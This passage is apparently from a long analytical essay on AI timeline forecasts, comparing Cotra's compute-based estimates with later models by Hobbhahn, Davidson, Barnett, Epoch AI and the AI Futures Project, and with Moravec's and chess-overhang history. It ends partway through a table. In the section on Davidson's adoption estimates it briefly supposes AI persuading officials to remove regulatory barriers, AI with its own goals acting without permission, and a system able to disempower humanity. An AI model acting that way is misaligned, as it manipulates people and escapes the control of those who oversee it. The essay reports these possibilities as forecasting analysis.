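In the dialogue, Yudkowsky also has an imaginary Open Philanthropy make a good reply. If Cotra's method would work with roughly the compute she estimated, her date is a soft upper bound, and a better method may well produce transformative AI sooner. If the method wouldn't work, the date is not an upper bound, but there is no reason to call it too late either. Yudkowsky granted that this had some force and separated his two complaints. He thought the biological estimate gave very little information about when AGI will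 arrive, and he believed on other grounds that Cotra's dates were too late.

Karnofsky answered that a design not too different from GPT-3's would be a strong contender for producing TAI, given enough compute and decades of further research. Yudkowsky had called this assumption "tentative" and probably false. Karnofsky agreed that it was tentative but thought it was probably true. He also found it odd to be confident that a new approach would dominate by 2040, since neural networks had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade.

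The evidence since then favours Karnofsky on this point. Astral Codex Ten concludes that progress since 2020 has mostly followed measurable trends in compute and algorithms, with no change of approach on the scale Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky suspected that a brain-sized copy of the GPT design would stop improving at about the level of GPT-4. By early 2026, AI systems were completing tasks that take people hours. But these systems rely on extra compute while working out an answer as well as on size, so nobody has tested the unmodified design Yudkowsky had in mind.

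Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates were probably too late. Developers look for the cheapest and fastest method, so AGI could come before 2050 if the existing approach succeeded early or if someone replaced it. Alexander's retrospective finds that, so far, the existing approach is succeeding early.

### If the compute becomes affordable early

Cotra's two corrections cancel only if the compute becomes affordable around the middle of the century. Crox's recalculation of Davidson's model gave an average date of 2030. Researchers would then have had ten years since Cotra's report, instead of 30, to find a different route and to assemble data, build environments and satisfy regulators. Karnofsky thought that even 15 years might be too few for the preparations. By Cotra's own reasoning, the correction for delays would then be the larger one, so a forecaster who moves the affordability date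 to 2030 should put the arrival date some years later.

It would also be a mistake to subtract years for methods that need less compute if the new date already accounts for them. Crox's date is early partly because algorithms improved much faster than Cotra expected. Most of the compute-saving methods found since 2020 have improved existing neural networks, and the formula counts those improvements as algorithmic progress. Only a method outside that trend would justify subtracting more years.

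The length of the delay is less certain than its existence. Cotra noted in 2022 that profitable early systems would attract more investment in hardware and software than her trends assumed. Developers can spend some of that money on data and environments, so they may remove these obstacles faster than a poorer industry would. More money does much less to speed up a regulator's decision or a test that has to run for a year.

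### A lower bar in 2022

In 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She expected her new dates to be volatile. They were her overall judgement, so the fair comparison is with her earlier judgement of about 2050 rather than the model's affordability date of 2052.

| Probability of TAI | Year in 2020 forecast | Year in 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
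| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 |

Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first was a change in what she counted as transformative. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, so that AI progress became many times faster. She expected this faster progress to soon produce systems that could automate science as well.

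Meeting the new bar takes less compute, since one field should be easier to automate than all of them. AI research also suits short training tasks, because programmers have published huge amounts of code and much of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program itself. A biology paper leaves out most of the thinking and laboratory work. Cotra had given weight to long training tasks because she thought a transformative model would have to learn difficult new skills as efficiently as people do. She now thought this ability could come later, with help from the first AI systems to do AI research. In the simplified calculation with Cotra's inputs, moving from the medium to the short horizon brings the affordability date forward from 2045 to 2036.

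The lag between affordability and arrival probably gets shorter too. Much of the data already exists, and a developer can use an AI system that does research internally without making it reliable enough for customers or seeking approval to sell it. In 2020, Cotra expected missing environments and regulation to cause delays, but both are less of an obstacle to this kind of system.

The lag after arrival gets longer, because an AI researcher that meets the 2022 definition still has to help build the AI scientist that meets the 2020 definition. In Cotra's illustration, if people would need ten years to get from one to the other, and AI makes research ten times faster, the step takes one year. Suppose the AI researcher arrives in 2040. The scientist then arrives in 2041, compared with 2050 if people had worked alone, and the change of definition makes only a one-year difference to the forecast.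 If AI only doubles the speed of research, the scientist arrives in 2045 and the difference is five years.

A commenter on Cotra's post doubted the speed-up would be so large. On two of the benchmarks where progress had surprised forecasters, researchers had combined fairly simple methods with a lot of compute. Replacing the researchers would not have made the computers faster. If experiments are the bottleneck, a system could meet a generous version of the 2022 bar long before any system meets the 2020 one.

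### Comparing dates for different events

A later forum exchange shows how easily these dates get mixed up. Cotra had said her dates were now close to another researcher's, which implied a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032. A commenter looked up the same years in the 2020 model, found about 5% for 2028 and 9–11% for 2031–2032, and concluded that her probabilities had risen about fivefold.

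The commenter noted that the 2020 percentages are for affordable compute, and that a working system would come later. Cotra's 2020 probabilities of TAI for those years should therefore have been lower, which makes the true increase more than fivefold. Another participant pointed out that the newer dates were for a much weaker milestone than the TAI of 2020, so her new probabilities of TAI should also be lower, which would reduce the increase.

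One reply in the exchange estimated that waiting for full TAI would add about two years to the median. If that also holds for Cotra, her median for TAI was 2033 or 2034. The 2020 model's probability was rising by about 1.5 percentage points a year around then, reaching 12–14% in those years, so her 50% is about a fourfold increase. This corrects only for the weaker milestone. Correcting for the time between affordability and arrival as well would make the increase larger, but nobody in the exchange estimated by how much.

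The same reply gave a median wait of less than two years between the two milestones, so adding that wait to the median date for the first milestone would give too early a date for the second.

By November 2026, the event in Cotra's 2022 definition was close enough for people to look for it directly. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems and where Cotra now works, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at the developer Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues report that METR estimated Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the earlier pace. This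 is less than the manyfold acceleration in her 2022 definition. But she wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year. This forecast is based on the estimated pace of research at one company, and no longer on the price of a training run.

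## What did later compute models assume about building and deployment?

Cotra used her own judgement to allow for the work that remains after the compute becomes affordable. Later forecasters changed her inputs, added an economic model or dropped the comparison with the brain, and each had to choose which event to forecast. Some forecast when the compute would become affordable, as she had. Others forecast when a working system would exist, or when the economic growth it causes would occur. Several also included part of the lag in their definition of the event, where readers can easily overlook it.

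### Hobbhahn's extra zero to four years

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn reran Cotra's model with inputs he found more plausible. In his version, a transformative model performs about a third as many operations per second as the brain, instead of ten times as many, and algorithms double in efficiency every 1.3 to 1.6 years. He also cut the weight of the evolution anchor from 10% to 3% and that of the genome anchor from 10% to 1%. The median date for available compute moved from 2052 to 2036. His version gives a 10% chance that the compute will be available by about 2025 and a 75% chance by about 2052.

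Hobbhahn stressed that these were dates when somebody *could* train the model. He guessed it would take another zero to four years to engineer the system, train it and see a transformative effect on the economy. That single range covers nearly every step on Heron's list, which took about seven years in the made-up example. Adding the range to the median puts the economic effect between 2036 and 2040.

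A lag of zero is hard to take literally, since training alone takes months. It makes more sense if much of the work is done before the affordability date, for example if businesses have already reorganised around weaker systems. Hobbhahn did not divide the range between engineering, training and adoption, and he gave no evidence for its length.

A four-year lag is small compared with the 27 years between his 10% and 75% dates, but it matters more for the early dates. In 2022 the 10% date was three years away, so a four-year lag would have more than doubled the wait.

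Hobbhahn also gave a personal median of 2041, five years later than his revised model's. The difference reflects other changes to the inputs and an allowance for wars, pandemics and other disruptions, so it is not an estimate of the lag. In December 2023 he moved his median for AGI to 2030 or earlier. He said he was now mostly confused about TAI, because he held conflicting beliefs about how powerful AI would affect the economy. He gave no new figure for the time between AGI and TAI.

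### What "readily" means in Davidson's forecast

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) kept Cotra's basic comparison but let partly capable AI speed up the research that leads to fully capable AI. The model forecasts the first year in which AI "could readily" automate all cognitive tasks.

A footnote sets two conditions for "readily". It must be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and rearrange their work so that AI can perform the task. They must also be able to finish those changes within a year if they prioritised them.

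Davidson's definition limits how long adopting an AI system would have to take, but actual adoption may take longer. Suppose an insurer could hand its claims work to an AI system after eight months of reorganisation. The system meets the definition for that work as soon as it exists, even if the insurer waits ten years to begin. If the reorganisation would take three years however hard the insurer tried, the system does not meet the definition, and the forecast date does not arrive until a better system exists.

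Full automation also requires enough computers to run the copies of an AI system that would replace human workers. Getting these computers adds no delay if training takes 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, Davidson's central estimate, because by the time a developer could train such a system, the world could run roughly ten trillion copies of it. If training takes far less compute, the system arrives when the world has fewer chips. Davidson thought that if training took less than about 10^28 FLOP, there might be too few copies to speed up AI research much.

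For Heron, the date in Davidson's simulation would fall closest to March 2031, when the hardware is in place. The simulation tracks spending on chips and the share that goes to the largest training run, not just whether somebody could pay for it. But it doesn't include the time the training takes.

### A model without deployment lags

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, list the assumption of "no lag between developing and deploying AI" as one of the model's limitations. According to the report, the model also leaves out data and training environments, and moves workers to new tasks as soon as AI takes over their old ones. The model does include a delay between designing better chips and producing them, because manufacturers sometimes have to upgrade a factory or build a new one.

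A slow rollout would delay the forecast date in Davidson's model but not in Cotra's, where rollout comes after that date. In Davidson's model, early systems help design chips and improve algorithms, and the growth they cause funds larger training runs. If businesses and laboratories are slow to use these systems, later ones arrive later too.

By a rough calculation, a year's lag in using AI for research delays the next system by well under a year. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed how much AI would be speeding up AI research by the time it could automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the wider economy. His cautious guess was 1.3 times, and a more aggressive one was 1.8 times. At 1.8 times, a laboratory that takes a year to put such a system to work does one year's worth of research in that time instead of 1.8. It then needs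 a little over five months at the faster pace to make up the difference. At 1.3 times, it needs less than three months.

Davidson expected lags of this kind to be short because AI research and chip production don't deal directly with customers, so they face fewer regulations and less public distrust. He was much less willing to trust the model's figures for the wider economy. The model's median doubling time for world output one year before full automation is 0.7 years, and he warned in a footnote that such growth is probably too fast because the model has no deployment lags.

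Davidson used his judgment to adjust for frictions missing from the model. He lengthened the time from 20% to 100% automation by about 30%, to allow for gathering data, moving workers and adopting AI in AI research. He also added about ten percentage points to the chance that this step takes less than a year, in case progress jumps suddenly. The two adjustments nearly cancel at the median, which rises from 2.9 years to 3, but the 90th percentile rises from 12.5 years to 20. Neither adjustment accounts for a deliberate delay of more than six months because of concern about catastrophic risks.

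### Three years of progress and ten years of adoption

Davidson separately estimated how quickly AI's abilities would grow and how quickly people would use them. He expected about three years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He expected actual use to take about ten years to spread from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%.

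Davidson guessed that full automation needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. If AI did nothing to speed up research, a developer's effective compute would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, and going from 20% to full automation would take eight years. With AI's help, his model gives five years under his best-guess inputs. The model's median falls to about three years when the simulations also sample other possible inputs, partly because many of those inputs imply a smaller compute gap.

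The ten-year figure is Davidson's judgement. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* points out that computers and the internet took decades to noticeably affect economic growth. It also predicts that workers and organisations that expect AI to replace them will try to block it, and that people will hesitate to hand over important decisions even with strong evidence that the AI is safe. Davidson said he was not confident in this estimate, which applies only to AI that does what people intend.

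Subtracting three from ten gives the number of years by which the lag between ability and use grows, not the total lag. For example, if AI could automate 20% of tasks in 2040 and all of them in 2043, but businesses didn't reach 20% until 2042, the lag would start at two years. Businesses would take ten more years to pass 95%, in 2052, nine years after AI could have done everything. That nine-year lag is the original two years plus seven.

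Davidson also thought the use of AI could catch up suddenly. A developer might keep its best systems for its own research and release them only after that research had stopped being worthwhile. By then the AI might be capable enough to help overcome regulatory barriers, perhaps by persuading officials that wider use would cure diseases. He expected AI with goals of its own to have an even faster effect, because it might act without permission.

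For these reasons, AI may become very capable before it has much effect on the economy. Davidson estimated a probability of about 15% that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to world output before some system could disempower humanity. He equated that sum with automating about 6% of cognitive tasks.

### Medians of 2043 and 2045

Both medians come from Monte Carlo analyses, which run a model many times with randomly chosen inputs. The 2043 median is from Davidson's June 2023 report, which used 10,000 runs. He took the training requirement from Cotra's distribution and multiplied it by ten, because automating every cognitive task is more demanding than reaching TAI.

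*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, part of the model's website, gives 2045. Epoch AI coded the model and ran the simulations for Davidson, according to its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Neither Davidson's report nor the website's description explains why their dates differ by two years. The median time from 20% to 100% automation also differs, at 2.9 years in the report and 3.6 on the website, so the two analyses probably used different inputs.

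A single run of Davidson's model with his best guesses gives 2044. He found that the date comes about five years earlier if developers can make up for a smaller training run by giving the AI longer to think. That may be why the AI Futures Project gives 2040 as the model's original forecast with Davidson's settings.

The training requirement affects the forecast date far more than the choice between these runs does. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 FLOP to about 10^31, the median date moved to late 2033. All of these dates are for what AI could readily do, so a date for actual use has to add the adoption lag.

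### Barnett's forecast of explosive growth

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, defined TAI by its effects on the world, so building a system is not enough to meet the definition. Under his definition, TAI arrives in the first year when world output or world energy consumption rises more than 30% above its previous yearly peak. It also arrives if fewer than a billion people remain alive, which covers a catastrophe without such growth.

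Barnett described the steps between starting to train AGI and seeing such growth. He guessed that the main training would take three to nine months, and that fine-tuning and safety evaluation would take another six to twelve. Deployment would then add one to three years even without regulation, because companies would have to build or repurpose hardware and people would have to change how they work. The total is 21 months to almost five years.

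He based the hardware delay on an estimate of how many AI workers the world's chips could run in 2023. He estimated that all the AI chips in the world that year were worth at most $75 billion, enough to buy 2.5 million H100s at $30,000 each. Those chips could perform at most 10^22 FLOP per second. If an AI worker needs 10^15 FLOP per second, one common estimate for the brain, they could run about ten million workers, compared with a human workforce of around three billion. A new chip factory takes about three years to build, so even perfect software could not have transformed the economy at once.

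Davidson expected no such shortage because his system arrives later, after decades of chip production. The time it takes to find enough hardware therefore depends on when AGI arrives and how fast the chip industry grows before then. Epoch AI more recently estimated that OpenAI alone now has about two-thirds as much hardware as Barnett's upper limit for the whole world in 2023.

Barnett estimated a date by putting a training requirement of 10^33 FLOP, with 2022 algorithms, into Davidson's model. The median year in which growth passed 30% was about 2032. He added about four years because robots were still unimpressive and most of the world's work is partly physical. The result, about 2036, fits his statement that TAI would probably arrive within 15 years if there were no substantial delays or disasters.

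Davidson's model assumes AI is deployed immediately, so the 2032 date includes no deployment delay. Barnett's four extra years must therefore cover both building the robots and the one to three years he expected deployment to take. That is possible if companies build robots and data centres at the same time, but he did not say whether they would.

He first put his overall median 20 to 30 years away, after allowing for regulation, other delays and the chance that the model was wrong. He later revised the text to about 20 years, with a probability curve whose median was 2045. Allowing for these delays and possible model error adds roughly nine years to 2036, more than twice what he added for robots. He expected regulation to cause a substantial delay but didn't give it a separate figure, so it's impossible to tell how many of the nine years come from regulation rather than doubts about the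 model.

One commenter objected that Barnett's model estimated when a developer could train AGI, while his definition required a huge effect on the economy. The commenter thought the first AGI might be expensive and much better at some tasks than others, and might need years or decades of improvement before economic output grew by 30% in a year. Barnett replied that the long tail of his distribution allowed for this. He also doubted that cost would be a problem. At the computing price he used, 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, an AI worker with the brain's speed would cost about $9 an hour to run.

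Another commenter thought Barnett had allowed for too much delay. A version of Davidson's model with low training requirements gave a 28% chance of full automation before 2030, while Barnett gave TAI only a 2% chance. The commenter thought there was at least a 20% chance of no significant delay, which by itself would imply nearly 6%. Barnett agreed that 3–6% would have been more reasonable. He changed the figure to 5% and later to 18%, though he said the later edit mostly corrected how his charting tool had drawn the curve.

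The same commenter argued that AI would not have to spread through the economy before it sped up research. Ten million AI workers would be few compared with three billion people, but they would far outnumber the world's machine learning researchers, of whom there were at most about 300,000. Regulators might also slow public products without slowing work inside a few companies. Barnett's lags fit his own milestone, but much of the delay would not apply to a forecast of AI that automates AI research.

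### Epoch AI's Direct Approach and GATE

Barnett also described the Direct Approach, Epoch AI's alternative to comparing AI with the brain. It assumes that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model is at least as competent as the expert. The question is then how much text a judge has to read to tell them apart. For an ideal judge, a simple approximation is

tokens needed ≈ ln(K) ÷ L

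where a token is a word or part of a word, K is the odds the judge wants before deciding, and L is the average evidence each token gives. L comes from scaling laws for prediction errors, which shrink as training compute grows. If L is 0.001 and the judge wants odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs about 4,600 tokens. A human judge who needs ten times as much text would have to read 46,000 tokens, which is longer than most scientific papers.

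Barnett thought that, with 2022 algorithms, fewer than about 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough to train a model whose writing is roughly indistinguishable from a person's over the length of a scientific paper. He called this a soft upper bound because developers may find ways to build TAI that take less compute than imitating people.

Epoch AI's interactive model combines this requirement with the usual trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms. It estimates when the required compute becomes affordable, and adds no time for construction, training or adoption. Barnett found that, with reasonable inputs, the model usually put TAI 5 to 45 years after 2023. He said this was not his own forecast, partly because it left out delays from outside the model.

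The interactive model also leaves out AI's contribution to its own development, which makes its dates too late. When Barnett switched this effect off in Davidson's model, full automation moved from about 2040 to 2053, a longer delay than most of the lags these forecasters added.

GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, includes this help. According to the AI Futures Project, it estimates the training requirement as Cotra does, then simulates how AI automates software and hardware research. With median inputs, it gives a date of 2034 for AGI. In its comparison, the AI Futures Project doesn't say whether that date is for a trained system or one already in use, or whether it includes any deployment lag. The nine-year gap between GATE's date and Davidson's 2043 may therefore not be a disagreement about the same event.

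### Arrival inside the developer

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 bases its compute requirement on measurements of existing AI. METR estimates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take people. The AI Futures Project extended the trend in these lengths to the point where AI could do all of a company's coding, then estimated the effective compute that such an AI would need.

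The model follows the compute and staff of the leading AI developer, so it forecasts when an ability will appear inside that company. It also allows growth to slow when the company runs into limits on chips, energy or investment. The forecast therefore already includes some of the time needed to put hardware in place. The model predicts later dates than the group's earlier one, and lower estimates of future compute and staff account for about one year of the difference.

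Its first main milestone is the Automated Coder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* describes it as the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company can reach this milestone without laying anyone off or telling the public. In the same update, Kokotajlo moved his median for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The AI Futures Project's version of AGI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. In a footnote, the group allows it the resources of a large technology company and "three months to prep". Like Davidson's "readily", this allows some preparation but doesn't require the AI to be in use. Davidson, however, gives each organisation up to a year to change its work, while here a single company has three months to prepare for nearly every remote job. The AI doesn't need to do all those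 jobs at once, so its developer doesn't need enough chips to replace the whole remote workforce.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a lag that the original model had left out. When researchers improve an algorithm, they have to train a new model before they get the full benefit. Including that training run in the simulation makes very fast progress less likely. If AI made research ten times faster but a training run still took three months, those three months would become a much larger share of the wait for each new system. Halstead also thought the simulation might leave out other steps that can't be sped up, so in a quarter of his simulated futures he required at least six months between the Automated Coder and AGI.

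In the same update, the AI Futures Project states that its forecasts now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without political delays such as a government slowdown. The group's earlier documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but the forecasters had not thought much about them, and some had assumed there would be none. Because Barnett's 2045 forecast allows for regulation, it would differ from these dates even if the forecasters agreed about the technology.

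The update also introduced a forecasting method based on how much AI already helps programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding at the leading companies twice as fast, and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. He thought the Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028.

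This method needs no separate lag for adoption by programmers, because the trend already reflects AI in use. Its weakness is that the speed-up is hard to measure. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that it had grown from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, but the forecasters suspected that employees overestimate it. A METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues had brought forward their forecasts for automated AI research.

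### Evidence for the lags

The forecasters had better evidence for the growth of compute than for the lags that follow it. Hobbhahn presented his estimate of zero to four years as a guess. Barnett supported his deployment lag with data on chip sales and factory construction times, which show that some delay was likely but don't establish that it would last one to three years. His estimates for the training and testing stages were also guesses.

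Davidson could cite the slow spread of computers and the internet, but his figure of ten years was a judgement about a technology that might spread quite differently. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its model's inputs have an empirical basis and calls the rest "intuitive guesses". The model's three months of preparation are part of a definition, so they need no evidence, but they are not an estimate of how long companies will take.

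None of these lags comes from measuring how long earlier AI systems took to appear once their compute became affordable. The table gives each forecaster's central date and the lags included in that date.

| Model | Event it dates | Central date | Lags in the date | Lags outside the date | Basis for the lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn, 2022 | Compute to train TAI is available | 2036 | None | 0–4 years to build, train and affect the economy | Guess |
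| Davidson, 2023 | AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks | 2043 or 2045 | Production of new chip designs | Training, data and actual adoption | Judgement, with earlier technologies as a guide |
| Barnett, 2023 | World output or energy use jumps 30%, or the population collapses | 2045 | Robotics, deployment and regulation | None intended | Some hardware data, but guessed lengths |
| Direct Approach, 2023 | The largest training run reaches the requirement | 2028–2068, depending on inputs | None | Construction, training and adoption | No lag estimated |
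| GATE, 2025 | AGI, as the AI Futures Project describes it | 2034 | Not given in that description | Not given in that description | Not given in that description |
| AI Futures Model, 2025–2026 | AI reaches a set ability inside the leading developer | Mid-2028 for the Automated Coder (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | Limits on compute growth and, since August 2026, training runs | Announcement, wider adoption and political delays | Some measured trends, otherwise guesses |

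## How long do AI systems take to appear once their compute is affordable?

In the 1970s, forecasters began using the price of computing to predict when AI would arrive, so some of the dates they gave for affordable compute have already passed. Those forecasts show what can go wrong when a forecaster prices the wrong computer. The chip orders, building sites and training runs of the past few years are better evidence of the lag between affordable compute and a working system, because outsiders can time them.

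### Moravec's $1,000 brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made several early forecasts of this kind. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power from the retina, because robot vision programs already did similar work. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 10^14 instructions a second.

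Moravec then extended the trend in computer prices and found that a machine this fast would cost $1,000 some time in the 2020s. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of that speed, and he expected their successors to pass it in about ten years. But his date depended on people's willingness to pay as well as their ability to, because he thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when people cost so much less.

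Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how his forecasts had changed over 30 years.

| Forecast made | Operations per second needed | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, costing a few billion dollars | About 10 years later |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with as much effort as weapons laboratories made | About 20 years later |
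| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | By about 2030 |

The requirement grew a hundredfold, and the budget shrank more than a millionfold because Moravec gave up hope that anyone would pay for an Apollo programme for AI. In 1974 he had found that the cost of a transistor was falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, the higher requirement accounts for about ten years of the slip and the smaller budget for more than 30.

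Cotra recalled in the interview with Filan that the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky reasoned in much the same way. They estimated the brain's computing power and expected AGI once a computer that powerful cost perhaps $1,000 or $10,000. Cotra said such forecasts tended to put AGI between 2010 and 2030, and she thought they gave too much probability to the 2020s.

### What happened when the hardware came

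By the early 2000s, several supercomputers could perform more than 10^13 operations a second, the speed Moravec had estimated for the brain in the mid-1980s. In 2004 Virginia Tech reached that speed by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. Nothing like human-level AI followed, and Moravec noted that roboticists had no access to such machines. The self-navigating vehicles that the company Seegrid was building at the time ran on about a billion operations a second, one ten-thousandth of his estimate for the brain.

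Cheap brain-scale computing also arrived roughly on schedule. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, and at the $30,000 price that Barnett assumed in 2023, Moravec's 10^14 instructions per second cost about $3,000. That was three times his target price, several years before 2030. The comparison is rough because AI chips reach this speed only with low-precision arithmetic, and one such operation is not equivalent to one of Moravec's instructions.

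Cotra attributes the early dates to forecasters estimating the price of a computer that could *run* a mind and underestimating what it would take to find the program. For scale, training Grok-3, a recent model that was not AGI, took more than 10^26 FLOP. A machine that performs 10^14 operations a second would need over 30,000 years to do that much work.

Moravec expected manufacturers to train robots on supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside each robot, and then copy the results into every robot they sold. But he still dated AI by the price of the robot's computer, and he underestimated how much computing power training would need. The supercomputer he described would take more than 30 years to complete Grok-3's training run. To finish in 100 days, it would have to be over 100,000 times as powerful as the robot's computer.

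Yudkowsky's objection to Cotra, that the compute a system needs depends on what its builders know, also applies to Moravec. If Yudkowsky is right, adding training compute to Moravec's estimate would not have produced a reliable date either. Some of the years since 2004 were then a wait for ideas, and a forecaster today could face another wait of unknown length. If Cotra is right, the necessary compute was not yet affordable in 2004, so the years since then are not a lag.

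### Old computers, new chess programs

A hardware overhang is a period in which enough compute exists for a capability but nobody yet has the method to use it. John McCarthy, who supervised Moravec's research, believed in the 1970s that AI was already in one. He wrote that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs.

Nobody can test that claim for human-level intelligence, but a similar test is possible in chess. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess programs have improved greatly since then, so an experimenter can run a modern one at the speed of an old computer to see how early it could have beaten him. Chess players have Elo ratings, which rise and fall with their results, and Kasparov's was about 2,850.

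*Measuring hardware overhang*, a blog post from August 2020, describes an experiment with Stockfish 8, one of the strongest traditional chess programs. The experimenter simulated 10,000 games in which it played slower versions of itself and several older programs. To imitate a slower computer, they reduced the number of positions the program could examine. They then converted each number into a processor speed and matched that speed to a year.

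Stockfish played at Kasparov's level on the equivalent of a 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor from 1994. Deep Blue needed 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. The experimenter estimated that the overhang peaked at slightly more than ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, by the same experimenter, revised this result in July 2021. It used recorded speeds of Stockfish itself on old processors, which are more reliable than general ratings of processor speed. The experimenter started from a setting at which Stockfish was rated 3,302 and repeatedly halved the number of positions it examined.

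| Positions examined per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 |
| 8,500 | 2,238 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 |

A sixteenfold cut from the top of the table removes fewer than 100 points, but a single halving near the bottom removes more than 300, so even excellent software can't make up for a very slow machine.

In the revised version, a home computer could have matched Kasparov in 1997 instead of 1994. The chess programs people ran on home computers did not reach his level until about 2006, so the overhang was about nine years. Deep Blue also beat Kasparov in 1997, so a better program would have allowed an ordinary PC to win instead of a supercomputer, but not necessarily any earlier. The better program might have won earlier on a supercomputer, but the experiment did not test this.

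The date of 1997 is approximate, as the experimenter warned that the match between speeds and years before 2000 could be wrong by a factor of a few. The published figures also allow an earlier date. Kasparov's rating corresponds to roughly 80,000 positions a move, or 3,600 a second at the average of 22.5 seconds a move used to set the ratings, and a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 could examine 6,200 a second.

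A third post, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, reverses the test. It first matched an old program called Rebel 6 against modern Stockfish, but Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the result could not show how large the gap was. It then compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one, while good home computers had become only about eight times faster. At that pace, hardware alone would have taken 13 years to bring the improvement that hardware and software together brought in eight. These were games of 30 seconds or less, and the ratio may differ in longer ones.

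### Why the chess gap is not a lag to add

The experimenter measured the overhang with software that did not exist in 1997, so these results do not show that AI arrives nine or ten years after its compute becomes affordable. A later reviewer of the first post pointed out that any progress in algorithms implies such an overhang, since a better program will always run on an older machine than its predecessor did. A forecaster applying Cotra's formula to chess would have predicted when each year's programs could win, and would have no reason to add nine years.

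A shortage of compute also explains part of the gap. In the comments on *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the experimenter explained that Stockfish's developers test a change to the program by playing thousands of quick games. A good home computer of 2021 ran Stockfish about 560 times as fast as a Pentium III from 1999, so a day of testing in 2021 would have taken a year and a half on the older machine. PCs of the late 1990s could run a champion program but were far too slow to develop one this way. Moravec's forecast has a similar weakness, because it considers the compute needed to run an AI system but not the compute needed to develop it.

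It's also unclear how far the result applies to neural networks. When the experimenter tried Leela Chess Zero, which uses one, it lost more strength on slow machines than Stockfish did. Some older computers could not have run the larger networks at all. The experimenter suspected that other kinds of AI might also have an overhang of two to three orders of magnitude, but tested only chess.

### Methods that waited for faster computers

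Deep Blue's method existed long before the hardware it needed. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, traces it to Chess 4.5, a program of the late 1970s. Earlier programmers had tried to imitate how people think about chess, and Chess 4.5 was the first sign that raw speed might work better. About 20 years passed before a machine was fast enough to beat the world champion. Progress in computer chess has been fairly regular since 1951, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. A large stock of idle compute would more likely have produced a sudden jump when somebody found the right method.

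Robotics had similar waits. In the 1990s, programs could pick out objects from a cluttered bin, but they took about an hour on a computer that ran ten million instructions a second, which made them useless in a factory until the hardware improved. Moravec estimated that the job needed a computer 1,000 times as fast, which would cut the time to under four seconds.

Moravec also had evidence that results come quickly once researchers get the compute. For decades, the computers available to them ran at about a million operations a second. Speeds began to rise around 1990 and had grown a hundredfold by the middle of the decade. Robots were soon driving long distances at speed, which earlier robots could not do. Programs that could learn unusual typefaces from examples appeared at about the same time. In these cases the lag was a few years at most.

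How long a system takes to appear depends mainly on whether developers have a method for building it when the compute becomes affordable. Since 2020, they have had a method that keeps improving with scale. If they can build a system by extending that method, the lag is the time it takes to order hardware, build a data center and train the model.

### Chips, buildings and power stations

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a developer has to wait for hardware at each level of investment.

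| What the developer must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
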